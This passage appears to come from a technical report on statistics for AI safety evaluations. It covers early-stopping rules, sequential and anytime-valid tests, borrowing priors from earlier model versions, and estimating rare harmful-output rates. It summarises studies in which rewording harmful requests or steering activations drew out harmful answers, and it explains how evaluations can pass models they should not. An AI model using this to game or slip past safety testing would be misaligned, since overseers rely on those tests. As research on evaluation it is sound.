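A Bayesian would draw the same conclusion about the harm rate from the same results, whether the tester fixed the number of runs in advance or stopped early because of what the results showed. If the true harm rate is p, the probability of getting k harmful outputs in n runs, in a particular order, and then stopping is p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) multiplied by the probability that the tester would stop at that point. If the tester decides when to stop using only the results, the second factor doesn't depend on p, so it cancels out of Bayes'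 theorem. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives this argument, called the Stopping Rule Principle, as a key reason for using Bayesian methods in tests that can end early.

Suppose a developer tests many models whose harm rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as the flat prior assumes, and checks the posterior after every run. Of the models that pass, 5.0% will have a harm rate at or above the limit, as expected with a 95% threshold. With the fixed test, the share is only 2.4%, because a test that always runs to the end often finishes with more evidence than the threshold requires. Checking after every run removes this margin, but the posterior probability is still correct.

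Frequentists judge a procedure by how often it goes wrong, and a tester with more chances to declare success will be wrong more often. Ciolino and colleagues simulated a trial in which both treatments work in 30% of patients. Someone who applied the usual 5% threshold each time they checked the data would have wrongly declared a difference a fifth of the way through. Early results are also unstable. With 143 patients in each group, a difference of 16 successes was statistically significant, but the same difference at the end of the trial wasn't.

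The frequentist objection matters for a safety test because real models don't resemble the collection that the flat prior describes. In the earlier example, half of a developer's candidates had a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and half were exactly at the limit. Checking the posterior after every run raises the share of bad models among those that pass from about 4% to 7.6%. If nine in ten candidates are bad, the share rises from 29% to 42%. In both cases the developer would report a posterior probability of at least 95% for each model that passed.

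A Bayesian can correctly reply that the prior was at fault, because the posterior would have been right under either rule if the developer's prior had matched the candidates. But the guarantee then depends on how accurate the prior is, and an outsider may have no way to check that.

The conditions easily fail in practice, as they do in Pilditch's own software. For individual test questions, the software uses a prior that depends on the results so far, and he notes that the Stopping Rule Principle does not strictly apply. He relies on the principle only for the model of whole groups of questions, which has a fixed prior. Even for such a model, in simulations where the questions differed moderately in difficulty, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. He attributes the gap to limited data.

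The developer can still satisfy both sides by stopping on a Bayesian rule and reporting the false-pass rate alongside the posterior.

### Which models save runs

How many runs early stopping saves depends heavily on the model's harm rate. The next table gives the average number of runs at several harm rates, with the chance of a pass in brackets. A second harmful output ends the test under every rule.

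| Harm rate | Stopping only when the result is certain | Predictive success stops | Predictive success and futility stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,840 (91%) | 4,050 (92%) | 3,680 (85%) |
| 1 in 5,000 | 4,480 (74%) | 3,940 (75%) | 3,360 (67%) |
| 1 in 2,000 | 3,260 (29%) | 3,090 (31%) | 2,330 (26%) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,950 (4.0%) | 1,930 (5.0%) | 1,260 (4.2%) |
| 5 in 1,000 | 400 (near 0) | 400 (near 0) | 200 (near 0) |

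A model with a harm rate of 5 in 1,000 produces its first harmful output after 200 runs on average and its second after 400. Stopping only at the second saves 92% of the 5,000 runs, and a futility stop at the first raises this to 96%. For a good model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, success stops save 19% of the runs, and adding futility stops raises this to 26%.

Part of that last saving comes from failing the good model by mistake. It has an 11% chance of producing a harmful output in its first 1,117 runs, and about two thirds of the tests that stop because of such an output would have ended in a pass. The futility stops therefore lower the model's chance of passing from 92% to 85%, while saving 370 runs on average.

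A developer who mostly tests good models should question that trade-off. A second test would take thousands of runs, and repeating a failed test until it passes would also bring back false passes. Lowering the futility cutoff improves the trade-off with few extra runs, as the next table shows.

| Futility cutoff | Average runs at 5 in 1,000 | Chance that a model at 1 in 10,000 passes | False passes at the limit |
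|---|---|---|---|
| No futility stops | 400 | 92% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 216 | 89% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 201 | 85% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 200 | 82% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 200 | 78% | 3.3% |

Very bad models usually produce a harmful output within the first few hundred runs, so the 1% cutoff catches most of them. Higher cutoffs save almost no additional runs on these models and fail many more good ones. Trials typically use cutoffs between 10% and 20%, according to Ciolino and colleagues. In the standard test, cutoffs in that range would lower the good model's chance of passing by 10 to 14 percentage points, partly because the flat prior is pessimistic.

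*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether a new version of an AI agent performs worse than the old one, puts the cost of a run at $0.01 to $1.00. At those prices, the 1,118 runs that a clean test saves would have cost about $11 to $1,118, not counting any human judges.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald published a different solution in 1945, which he developed for quality control. His sequential probability ratio test is built for checks after every observation and has no maximum length. It compares two specific harm rates, a bad one, p0, and a good one, p1. After n runs with k harmful outputs, the tester calculates the logarithm of how much better the good rate explains the results, which *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) writes as

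L = k × ln(p1/p0) + (n − k) × ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

L is the logarithm of the inverse of the likelihood ratio that Kaur uses to measure the evidence in a test report. Each clean run raises L slightly, and each harmful output lowers it sharply. The model passes when L reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and fails when L drops to ln(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the intended chance of passing a model at p0, and β is the intended chance of failing a model at p1.

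In the running example, p0 is the limit of 1 in 1,000, and the developer might choose a p1 of 1 in 5,000 and set both error rates to 5%. The model then passes when L reaches ln 19, or 2.944. Each clean run adds 0.0008, so a clean test takes 3,679 runs. A harmful output subtracts ln 5, or 1.609, which takes another 2,011 clean runs to make up. A model with one harmful output therefore passes after 5,690 runs. One harmful output alone never fails the model, but a second fails it if it comes by run 344, and a third if it comes by run 2,356.

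Wald's boundaries only approximate the intended error rates. In this example, the false-pass rate is about 5.1%, and a model that produces harmful outputs in 1 in 5,000 runs passes about 97% of the time, after an average of roughly 5,800 runs. A fixed test with similar error rates would need about 9,150 runs and allow up to four harmful outputs. For such a model, the sequential test saves about 37% of the runs on average, although about one time in seven it would need more than 9,150.

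Wald's test compares less favorably with the standard test if the developer is limited to 5,000 runs. A model can then pass only if it produces no harmful outputs during the test, since even one delays the earliest possible pass to run 5,690. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass 69% of the time, compared with 91% under the standard test. Wald's test saves runs when the developer can extend an undecided test, but a fixed limit can waste runs by ending the test before it reaches a decision.

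The developer also has to choose the good rate. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) recounts Wald's advice to pick the smallest difference from the bad rate that matters in practice, and notes that the chance of missing a real difference depends on the true value. In the example, the developer set a 5% chance of failing for a model at 1 in 5,000. A model at 1 in 2,000 is also below the limit but is much more likely to fail.

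### Tests that stay valid whenever the tester stops

Wald's test assumes that the tester stops only when the results cross a boundary. But testers may also stop because the money has run out or a release date has arrived. Anytime-valid tests keep their false-pass guarantee whatever the reason for stopping, provided the decision to stop uses only the results so far.

Zhou and colleagues explain such tests through betting. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the model's harm rate is below the limit. The rules make the bet unprofitable on average if it isn't, so a large gain is evidence that the rate is below the limit. In the running example, the tester might bet on a harm rate of 1 in 5,000. Each clean run then multiplies the money by 0.9998/0.999, a gain of about 0.08%, and each harmful output cuts it to a fifth.

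For a model exactly at the limit, the average result of a bet is

0.999 × (0.9998/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.9998 + 0.0002 = 1,

so the tester neither gains nor loses on average. For a worse model, the tester loses. A theorem known as Ville's inequality limits the chance that money in such a game ever reaches 20 times the starting amount to 1 in 20. The developer can therefore look after every run, pass the model as soon as the money reaches 20, and still keep false passes at or below 5%.

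This test uses the same likelihood ratio as Wald's, but with a threshold of 20 instead of 19. It passes a model after 3,743 clean runs, or after 5,755 runs with one harmful output. Other bets give a different balance between these two numbers.

| Harm rate the tester bets on | Runs needed with no harmful output | Runs needed with one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,987 | 7,374 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 3,743 | 5,755 |
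| 1 in 10,000 | 3,327 | 5,885 |
| 0 | 2,995 | never passes |

Betting on a harm rate of zero reproduces the simple zero-harm test, since one harmful output loses all the tester's money. Betting on a higher rate loses less on each harmful output but also earns less on each clean run. If the tester makes the same bet on every run, no rate lets a model with one harmful output pass within 5,000 runs. This limitation comes from allowing the tester to stop at any time, so a developer who is sure to follow a fixed plan can avoid it.

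Zhou and colleagues designed their tests for a different purpose, finding groups of inputs on which a system performs badly. Their auditor chooses each new case based on earlier results, and a pass means that this strategy found no weak group. A pass supports a claim about the whole system only if the auditor would find any weak group that exists. The researchers report reaching conclusions with as few as 20 observations in some cases, but that is too few to establish a low harm rate. Even if the tester bets on a rate of zero, 20 clean runs can rule out only harm rates above about 14%.

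A guarantee at every stopping time can also be far more expensive than it needs to be. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, tests whether a model's rate of invalid answers to a particular question stays within a set limit. The system answers only if the test confirms this, and otherwise declines. After n attempts, his upper bound on the rate is the observed rate plus

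√(ln(2 × log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n)),

where δ is the allowed error probability. With no invalid answers and δ at 5%, bringing this bound down to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3.4 million attempts, roughly 900 times as many as the betting test. The bound is so loose because it applies the same margin of error whether the observed rate is near zero or near 50%, although rates near zero vary much less by chance. It may be adequate for the higher limits that make sense for individual questions, but it's unsuitable for showing that harm is rare.

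### What studies on language models have saved

The published savings on language models range from 0% to 97%. Most come from studies designed to measure a score precisely, with no limit to test against, so they give little indication of how quickly a developer can show that harm is rare.

#### Tests against a limit

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, is the study closest to the standard test. To check whether a model's success rate on a dangerous task is below a safety threshold, it derives exact tests for a fixed number of trials and a sequential version based on Wald's test. If the model lacks the capability, the sequential version saves up to 40% of the trials on average without weakening the guarantees. The 37% saving in the example above is close to this, but both figures are averages, and a test that happens to produce a harmful output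 or two will save less.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also apply their methods to published evaluations. They find that several widely cited reports that a model lacks a capability used too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. A stopping rule, which saves trials, would not help these evaluations because they needed more.

The same paper provides corrections for testing several capabilities at once. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error probability by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and a limit of 1 in 1,000 for each, a zero-harm test would need 5,296 clean runs per capability instead of 2,995. The correction matters if a developer wants to make a separate claim about each capability. A developer who releases the model only if it passes all ten tests doesn't need it, because a model that exceeds the limit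 on any capability would have at most a 5% chance of passing that capability's test.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) mainly study precision in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, but they include one stopping rule with a limit. They simulated stopping tests early, using results from 206 models that work with both images and text. They checked the results in batches and used Pocock's scheme to adjust for the repeated checks.

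In the experiment with a limit, testing stopped as soon as a model was clearly below 60 points out of 100. For the other models, testing continued until their scores were known to within 2 points. This took 30% of the full number of test questions, compared with 50% without the 60-point rule. The rule removed 86 models early, so here too, much of the saving came from models clearly below the limit.

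The same statistical method would not suit a limit of 1 in 1,000. Arviv and colleagues assume that the average score is approximately normally distributed, which is reasonable for scores around 60 points and large samples. In the standard test, a model at the limit produces five harmful outputs on average, and a model passes if it produces at most one. The distribution of such small counts is too lopsided for a normal approximation, so the developer needs the exact binomial calculation.

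#### Tests that seek precision

Arviv and colleagues' main result is that testers could skip 80% of the questions if they needed to know a model's score only to within 2.5 points. A rule that stopped testing when further questions hardly improved the estimate saved 44%. In comparisons between two models, their method usually saved at least 60% of the questions when the scores differed by more than 2 points, but typically needed the full set when they differed by less than 1.2.

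Pilditch's software, optstop, also stops when an estimate is precise enough. By default it uses a 97% credible interval, a range with a 97% posterior probability of containing the true value. In his experiments, the rule was to stop once this interval was narrower than 5 percentage points. He tested nine settings, which combined three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. In each, he ran all 2,000 planned trials, about 200 questions with ten attempts at each, and recorded where the software would have stopped.

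It would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. The scores at the stopping points differed from the scores on the full set of trials by an average of 0.6 percentage points. Savings were largest for continuous scores, which carry more information per trial than a yes or no. In the three settings with yes-or-no outcomes, savings ranged from 59% to 84%.

The limit in the standard test is 1 in 1,000, so an interval 5 percentage points wide is 50 times the limit. Under a simple flat prior, 68 clean runs are enough to narrow the 97% interval to that width, but the posterior probability that the harm rate is below the limit is then only 6.7%. An estimate that is precise by the standards of an ordinary benchmark can therefore do little to settle whether the harm rate is below the limit.

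Stopping early is risky when the event being measured is rare, so optstop delays the stop if the estimated success rate is below 1%. It does this by multiplying the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so none of them triggered this safeguard, and Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data.

In one simulated data set with an actual success rate of 0.65%, the software without the safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times too high. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Stronger versions of the safeguard used between 1,590 and 1,920 of the 2,000 trials and improved the estimate only slightly. In the simple flat-prior calculation, a fivefold stricter target raises the minimum from 68 clean runs to 348 and raises the posterior probability that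 the rate is below 1 in 1,000 to about 30%.

To test the 1 in 1,000 limit with optstop, a tester would have to change its statistical model as well as ask for a much narrower interval. The statistical model for groups of yes-or-no questions doesn't allow the success rate on any question to fall below about 0.25%, which keeps the calculations stable. If the tester counted harmful outputs as successes, the estimated harm rate could never be lower than about 1 in 400, however many clean runs the AI model produced.

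#### Choosing which prompt to run next

Kher and colleagues, who extend a 2025 workshop paper by Longjohn and colleagues, save runs by choosing which prompt to run next instead of by stopping early. They estimate how many prompts in a fixed set a model handles reliably, for example with a success rate above 90%. Each prompt's success rate has its own Beta posterior. After every run, their method picks the prompt whose next result should most reduce the uncertainty about this count. It therefore runs a prompt more often when it is unclear whether the model handles that prompt reliably.

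The method reached the same accuracy with 43% to 44% fewer runs than taking the prompts in turn on two sets of tasks for AI agents: 15 simulated household tasks and 27 questions that require web searches. It saved more than half of the runs on a benchmark that compares the answers of two chatbots.

The result on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, is more relevant to safety testing. Kher and colleagues gave 100 of the requests to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, and counted how many it refused more than 95% of the time. Here their method had no significant advantage over testing the requests in turn. The model refused most of the requests almost every time, and confirming a refusal rate above 95% takes many runs per request. Both methods therefore used most of their runs on the same requests.

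When the researchers counted requests with a refusal rate above 80%, or above a lower threshold, their method saved between 54% and 84% of the runs, depending on the threshold. A few runs were enough to classify the requests that the model almost always refused, and the remaining runs went to the few doubtful requests.

A harm limit of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to a threshold of 99.9%, far stricter than the one at which the advantage disappeared. With a flat prior for each request, showing that a single request stays below this limit takes at least 2,994 clean runs. Showing it for all 100 requests takes about 300,000, regardless of the order in which the tester runs them. The standard test needs far fewer runs because it supports a weaker claim, that the average harm rate over all prompts is below the limit. This can be true even if a few prompts are very dangerous, as long as they are rare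 enough.

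## How are an earlier version's results turned into a prior?

A developer who tests a new version of a model usually has results from the version before it. Suppose the earlier version produced one harmful output in 10,000 runs. That rate is a tenth of the limit, so the developer would like to use those runs to shorten the standard test for the new version. But the new version may behave differently, so the developer has to decide how much the old runs should count.

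### Counting every earlier run in full

The simplest method is full pooling, which treats the old and new runs as if they came from one model. Updating the flat prior with the earlier results gives Beta(2, 10,000), which becomes the prior for the new version. Under this prior, the probability that the new version's rate of harmful outputs is below the limit is 99.95%. The standard test requires 95%, so the new version passes before its first run.

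Bad results would hardly change that. If the developer completed all 5,000 runs, the new version could produce seven harmful outputs, an observed rate of 1.4 in 1,000, and still pass.

Full pooling fails because it assumes the two versions have the same harm rate, which is what the test ought to check. Once any version had passed the standard test, every later version would start with a posterior probability above 95% and pass as well.

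### The power prior

A compromise is to count each earlier run as a fraction of a run. In *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, Ibrahim and Chen (2000) proposed the power prior, a general way to do this. It raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power w between 0 and 1, the borrowing weight, and multiplies the result by the prior the analyst would have used without those data.

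In the example, the likelihood of one harmful output in 10,000 runs is proportional to p × (1 − p)^9,999. With a weight of 0.2 it becomes

p^0.2 × (1 − p)^1,999.8.

The flat prior is constant, so multiplying by it changes nothing, and the result is Beta(1.2, 2,000.8). In effect, the developer has counted 0.2 harmful outputs and 1,999.8 clean runs. For k harmful outputs in n earlier runs, the general formula is Beta(1 + wk, 1 + w(n − k)). *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* uses the same formula to apply results from an adult trial to a trial in children.

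A weight of 1 is full pooling, and a weight of 0 ignores the earlier version. The next table shows what happens in between.

| Borrowing weight | Prior for the new version | Probability of being below the limit before any run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | Beta(1.1, 1,000.9) | 59% |
| 0.2 | Beta(1.2, 2,000.8) | 82% |
| 0.37 | Beta(1.37, 3,700.6) | 95% |
| 0.5 | Beta(1.5, 5,000.5) | 98% |
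| 1 | Beta(2, 10,000) | 99.95% |

A weight of about 0.37 is enough for the new version to pass without any testing. A developer might consider this weight cautious, because it discards nearly two thirds of the earlier evidence.

*Augmenting Treatment Arms With External Data Through Propensity‐Score Weighted Power Priors* notes that it is unclear how to set the power prior's weight, which is why statisticians have proposed estimating it from the data. This requires a prior for the weight itself. If the developer treats every weight from 0 to 1 as equally probable, the probability that the new version is below the limit starts at about 88%. That is higher than with a fixed weight of 0.2, even though the equal probabilities are meant to express ignorance about the weight.

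An analyst who estimates the weight also has to rescale the power prior for each possible weight so that its total probability is 1, as Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) explain in *From priors to performance*. Without this step, a prior on the weight that looks neutral can favour some weights over others.

The largest safe weight also depends on the number of earlier runs. If the earlier version had produced ten harmful outputs in 100,000 runs, its observed rate would be the same, but a weight of 0.037 would be enough for the new version to pass untested. A developer who always used a weight of 0.2 would eventually have so many earlier runs that no new version needed a test. The number of runs the prior is equivalent to is therefore more informative than the weight.

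### How many runs a prior is worth

The effective sample size of a prior is the number of observations that would provide the same amount of information. *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size* describes the basic idea as finding how many extra observations a vague prior would need to produce about the same posterior as the informative prior.

The effective sample size of Beta(a, b) is a + b, so the flat prior counts as two runs and Beta(1.2, 2,000.8) counts as 2,002, of which 2,000 come from the earlier version. In general, as Chen and colleagues note, a power prior borrows roughly the weight times the number of earlier runs.

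The new version passes without any testing once the developer borrows the equivalent of about 3,700 full-weight runs with an observed rate of 1 harmful output in 10,000. This threshold is the same whether the developer gives a large weight to a few earlier runs or a small weight to many.

Effective sample size measures how much information a prior contains, not whether that information favors the new version. Beta(20, 1,982) also has an effective sample size of 2,002 runs, but its mean is 1 in 100, ten times the limit. A prior equivalent to about 2,000 runs can also shorten a test by fewer than 2,000 runs. With Beta(1.2, 2,000.8), a test with no harmful outputs reaches a 95% posterior probability that the rate is below the limit after about 1,370 runs instead of 2,994. The saving is only about 1,620 runs because the prior includes a fifth of a harmful output from the earlier version, which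 counts against the new one.

### Letting the harm rate change between versions

The power prior has a deeper weakness than the choice of weight, because it still treats both versions as having the same harm rate and only counts the earlier data as if they came from fewer runs. This doesn't address a developer's worry that the new version is worse, even though the earlier version's rate was indeed low.

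Hierarchical models represent this possibility directly. They give each version its own harm rate and assume that the rates are related. In the simplest model for two versions,

ln(new harm rate) = ln(earlier harm rate) + change,

where the change follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Its standard deviation is the between-version spread, s. Logarithms make sense here because harm rates can differ by factors of ten or more. With a spread of 1, about two thirds of new versions have a harm rate within a factor of 2.7 of the previous version's, in either direction. With a spread of 2, the factor is 7.4.

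If the developer knew that the earlier version's harm rate was 1 in 10,000, the new version's rate would have to be more than ten times as high to exceed the limit. The probability that it stays below the limit is Φ(ln 10 / s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The third column of the table gives this probability. But the developer has only an estimate of the earlier rate, based on one harmful output. The last column allows for this by averaging the probability over Beta(2, 10,000), the distribution that the flat prior and the earlier runs give for that rate.

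| Between-version spread | Typical change | Below the limit, earlier rate known | Below the limit, earlier rate estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 2.7 | 98.9% | 93.4% |
| 1.5 | factor of 4.5 | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| 2 | factor of 7.4 | 87.5% | 80.8% |

More runs of the earlier version can at most close the gap between the last two columns. With a spread of 2, the probability would stay at 87.5% even if a million earlier runs confirmed the rate of 1 in 10,000. This is a major advantage over a power prior with a fixed weight, under which enough earlier runs can determine the test's result without any runs of the new version.

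With a hierarchical prior, a new model can still pass without being tested if the spread is small enough. In the example, this happens at spreads below 1.4 if the developer knows the earlier version's rate, and below about 0.9 if the developer only has an estimate of it.

A hierarchical prior with a spread of 2 and a power prior with a borrowing weight of 0.2 give nearly the same starting probability, 81% and 82%. But the probability that the new version's harm rate exceeds 1 in 100, ten times the limit, is about 2.5% under the hierarchical prior and about 4 in a billion under the power prior. Anybody who thinks a new version could occasionally turn out much worse than the last therefore has reason to distrust the power prior, even with a small weight.

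#### Two forms of the hierarchical prior

The model above is a simple commensurate prior, which centres the new version's parameter on the earlier version's. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho, 2026) describes such priors as a common choice when there is a single earlier source. The prior's spread can be fixed, as it is here, or given its own prior.

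With several earlier versions, the analyst can use a meta-analytic-predictive prior. The analyst models the log harm rates of all versions, old and new, as draws from one normal distribution with an unknown mean and standard deviation. In the two-stage method that Ohigashi and colleagues describe, the analyst first fits this distribution to the earlier results and uses it to predict the next version's rate. That prediction is the prior, which the analyst then updates with the new runs. The analyst can write the prior down before the new test starts, which Chen and colleagues consider useful for submissions to regulators.

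The standard deviation in this model measures how far versions lie from their common mean, while the between-version spread measures how far they lie from each other. The difference between two independent draws varies more than either draw does around the mean, so a standard deviation of 1 corresponds to a between-version spread of about 1.4. A developer who takes a value from one model and uses it in the other without converting it will borrow too much or too little.

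The meta-analytic model also ignores the order of the versions. This suits a collection of hospitals better than a series of models, where the latest version is probably the best guide to the next. A developer can instead centre each version on the one before it. Changes then accumulate, so a version two steps back differs from the new one with a spread of √2 × s and provides less information about it.

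Both models, as described here, assume that the new version is as likely to be worse as better. A developer who expects an improvement could centre the change below zero, but the prior would then include an improvement that the test has not yet shown.

### Why one earlier version cannot reveal the spread

The prior's spread describes how much harm rates change between versions. The developer can't estimate it from a single earlier version, which provides only one harm rate, and has to get it from another source. That version's 10,000 runs would be equally probable whether the harm rates of successive versions were nearly identical or differed by factors of a hundred.

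Data from a few more versions doesn't make the estimate of the spread much more precise. Suppose a developer knows the exact harm rates of three earlier versions, which gives two changes between versions. If the changes are normally distributed around zero, the 95% confidence interval for their spread runs from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate. With an estimate of 1 and an earlier rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability that the new version is below the limit could be anywhere from 64% to nearly 100%. Even with ten changes, the interval runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Real data would be less informative than this, because the earlier rates are also estimates.

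The assumed spread therefore strongly affects the verdict. In the example with a known earlier rate, increasing the spread from 1 to 2 raises the probability that the new version is at or above the limit from 1.1% to 12.5%. Giving the spread its own prior makes the uncertainty explicit, but the developer must still choose that prior. For hierarchical models, Chen and colleagues advise giving the most attention to the scale of this prior, because it controls most of the borrowing.

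Effective sample size is also less helpful here than for a Beta prior, because its definitions disagree. One definition counts how many runs at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would determine the log harm rate as precisely as the prior does. If the earlier rate is known, a prior with a spread of 1 is equivalent to about 10,000 runs, and one with a spread of 2 to about 2,500. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* instead averages the information from each observation over all the rates that the prior allows, which makes the same priors equivalent to about 6,100 and 360 runs. These numbers are smaller because a wide prior includes much higher harm rates, at which a few hundred runs would be informative.

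A developer who reports that a prior is "worth 2,500 runs" should therefore say how they calculated that number. It is more useful to report the spread, the resulting probability of being below the limit, and how the verdict would change with a larger spread. Measured changes between real versions are the best guide to a reasonable spread, and these changes can be large.

Most Bayesian borrowing methods let the new results influence how much the earlier ones count. In *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026) found 184 Bayesian methods in the medical literature, of which 164 adapt in this way and 20 use fixed weights. Some adaptive methods add a vague component to the prior, which gets more weight if the new results conflict with the earlier ones. Adaptive methods need enough new results to detect a conflict, so the starting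 prior still has to be reasonable.

### What has to match before results can be borrowed

The between-version spread is meant to cover changes in the model. If the test has also changed, the two harm rates measure different things, and giving the earlier results a small weight or using a wide spread doesn't reliably correct for that. *Systematically Defined Informative Priors in Bayesian Estimation* warns that borrowing from studies with different populations or assessments can cause bias and more false positives. It recommends giving earlier results a large weight only if their designs are comparable. For a model test, this means comparing five things.

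The prompts matter most, because small changes in wording can have very large effects. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports an experiment in which a separate model reworded each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to get around the safeguards. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 28% chance with the most dangerous rewording. This is an extreme case because it compares the original with the worst of 25 alternatives. But a developer who replaces the prompts between versions could easily mistake their effect for an improvement in the model.

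Both tests should therefore draw their prompts from the same distribution. If only the mix of topics has changed, the developer can reweight the earlier results by topic, provided the earlier test covered every topic in the new one. Reweighting works poorly when harm is rare, because one harmful output in 10,000 runs gives hardly any information about how the harm rate varies between topics.

The sampling settings must also match. A model that always chooses the most probable next word gives the same answer to a prompt every time. In *Estimating Tail Risks*, Llama-3.1-8B tested this way gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the model instead chose words at random according to their probabilities, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples per request. Results from the first kind of test would be of little use for predicting how a version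 behaves in the second.

Safeguards outside the model are easy to overlook. Suppose the earlier version ran behind a filter that blocked nine out of ten harmful outputs, and the new version runs without one. The earlier rate of 1 in 10,000 then corresponds to 1 in 1,000 for the model alone, which is the limit.

The judge and the definition of harm must also stay the same. In the same experiments, the judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers called an answer harmful if it scored at least 0.75. A cutoff of 0.5 would have given the same harm rate or a higher one for the same answers. A developer who has stored the earlier outputs can fix such a mismatch by rescoring them all with the new judge. Different prompts, settings or safeguards usually require new runs of the earlier version, which cost as much as runs of the new one.

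### Priors without an earlier version

A developer may have no earlier version, or none with comparable results. It can then centre the prior on an estimate from one of several methods that estimate rare harm from relatively few runs. The developer also needs to know how wrong the estimate might be, because that determines the prior's width.

#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling replaces the model with a less safe one, then corrects for the replacement. *Estimating Tail Risks* creates the less safe model by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations while it generates text. The researchers find these numbers by comparing the average activations for safe and unsafe examples. Blending the two models' word probabilities, or switching to the original model after the first few words, can keep the steered model close to the original.

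Each harmful output x from the steered model then counts with the weight

(probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the steered model).

A harmful output that the steered model is a thousand times more likely to produce than the unsteered model counts as a thousandth of a harmful output. Adding up these weights for all the harmful outputs and dividing by the total number of samples gives an estimate of the unsteered model's harmful output rate that is correct on average.

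The researchers tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models. Estimates from 1,000 steered samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The comparison provides little evidence about harm much rarer than that. A request with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing no harmful output in 10,000 ordinary samples, and the researchers left out requests that produced none. The method produced estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which ordinary sampling on this scale can't check. Its estimate can be far too low if the original model's typical harmful outputs are ones that the steered model rarely writes, because a small sample will usually miss them.

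A more basic problem is that the method estimates the probability of harm for one prompt at a time, but the limit applies to the average over all prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 always produces harm, a random sample of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of missing every such prompt, however efficiently the method samples the outputs for each prompt.

Searching over prompts is harder, and so far the evidence comes from much simpler systems. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used tiny models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often random strings of text would lead to one particular next word. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4 billion random inputs, lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. With about 65,000 model calls, importance sampling over inputs gave better estimates than either plain sampling or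 a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activations. They point out that importance sampling must find inputs that cause the rare output, so it fails when those inputs are too hard to find.

#### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability of a harmful output for each prompt in a small sample. It then uses the riskiest prompts to predict how risky the worst ones will be in a much larger, unseen sample.

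Jones and colleagues convert each probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score, plotted against that score, often follows a straight line for the highest scores. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. They can then use 1,000 prompts to predict the score that only one prompt in 100,000 exceeds.

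The method was tested mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, using prompts requesting instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. The next table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The simpler method in the last column fits a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest.

| Forecast | Error using the riskiest prompts | Error using all prompts |
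|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set risk | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, highlights that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000. The share was lower, at 72%, across the wider range of settings for the worst prompt. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a safety test, a prior based on an underestimate makes it easier for a bad model to pass.

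The last row of the table is the most relevant to a harm rate, because the chance of at least one harmful output depends on all the prompts. Its average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude is a factor of 20. If errors in forecasting the harm rate were about as large and normally distributed on the log scale, their standard deviation would be about 3.8 in natural logarithms, nearly twice the largest between-version spread considered above. A forecast of 1 in 10,000 would then give only a 73% probability that the model is below the limit, which is still a far more realistic starting point than the flat prior's 0.1%.

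The forecasts covered samples at most a thousand times larger than the ones used to make them, and Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution of prompts. In most of the experiments, they also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it directly from the model's word probabilities. A harm rate has to include every harmful answer, however worded. A smaller experiment with repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring such a rate, and the average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17. But the researchers estimated those probabilities from 100 to 500 outputs per prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about the much lower rates relevant to the standard test.

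#### Interpolating between two models

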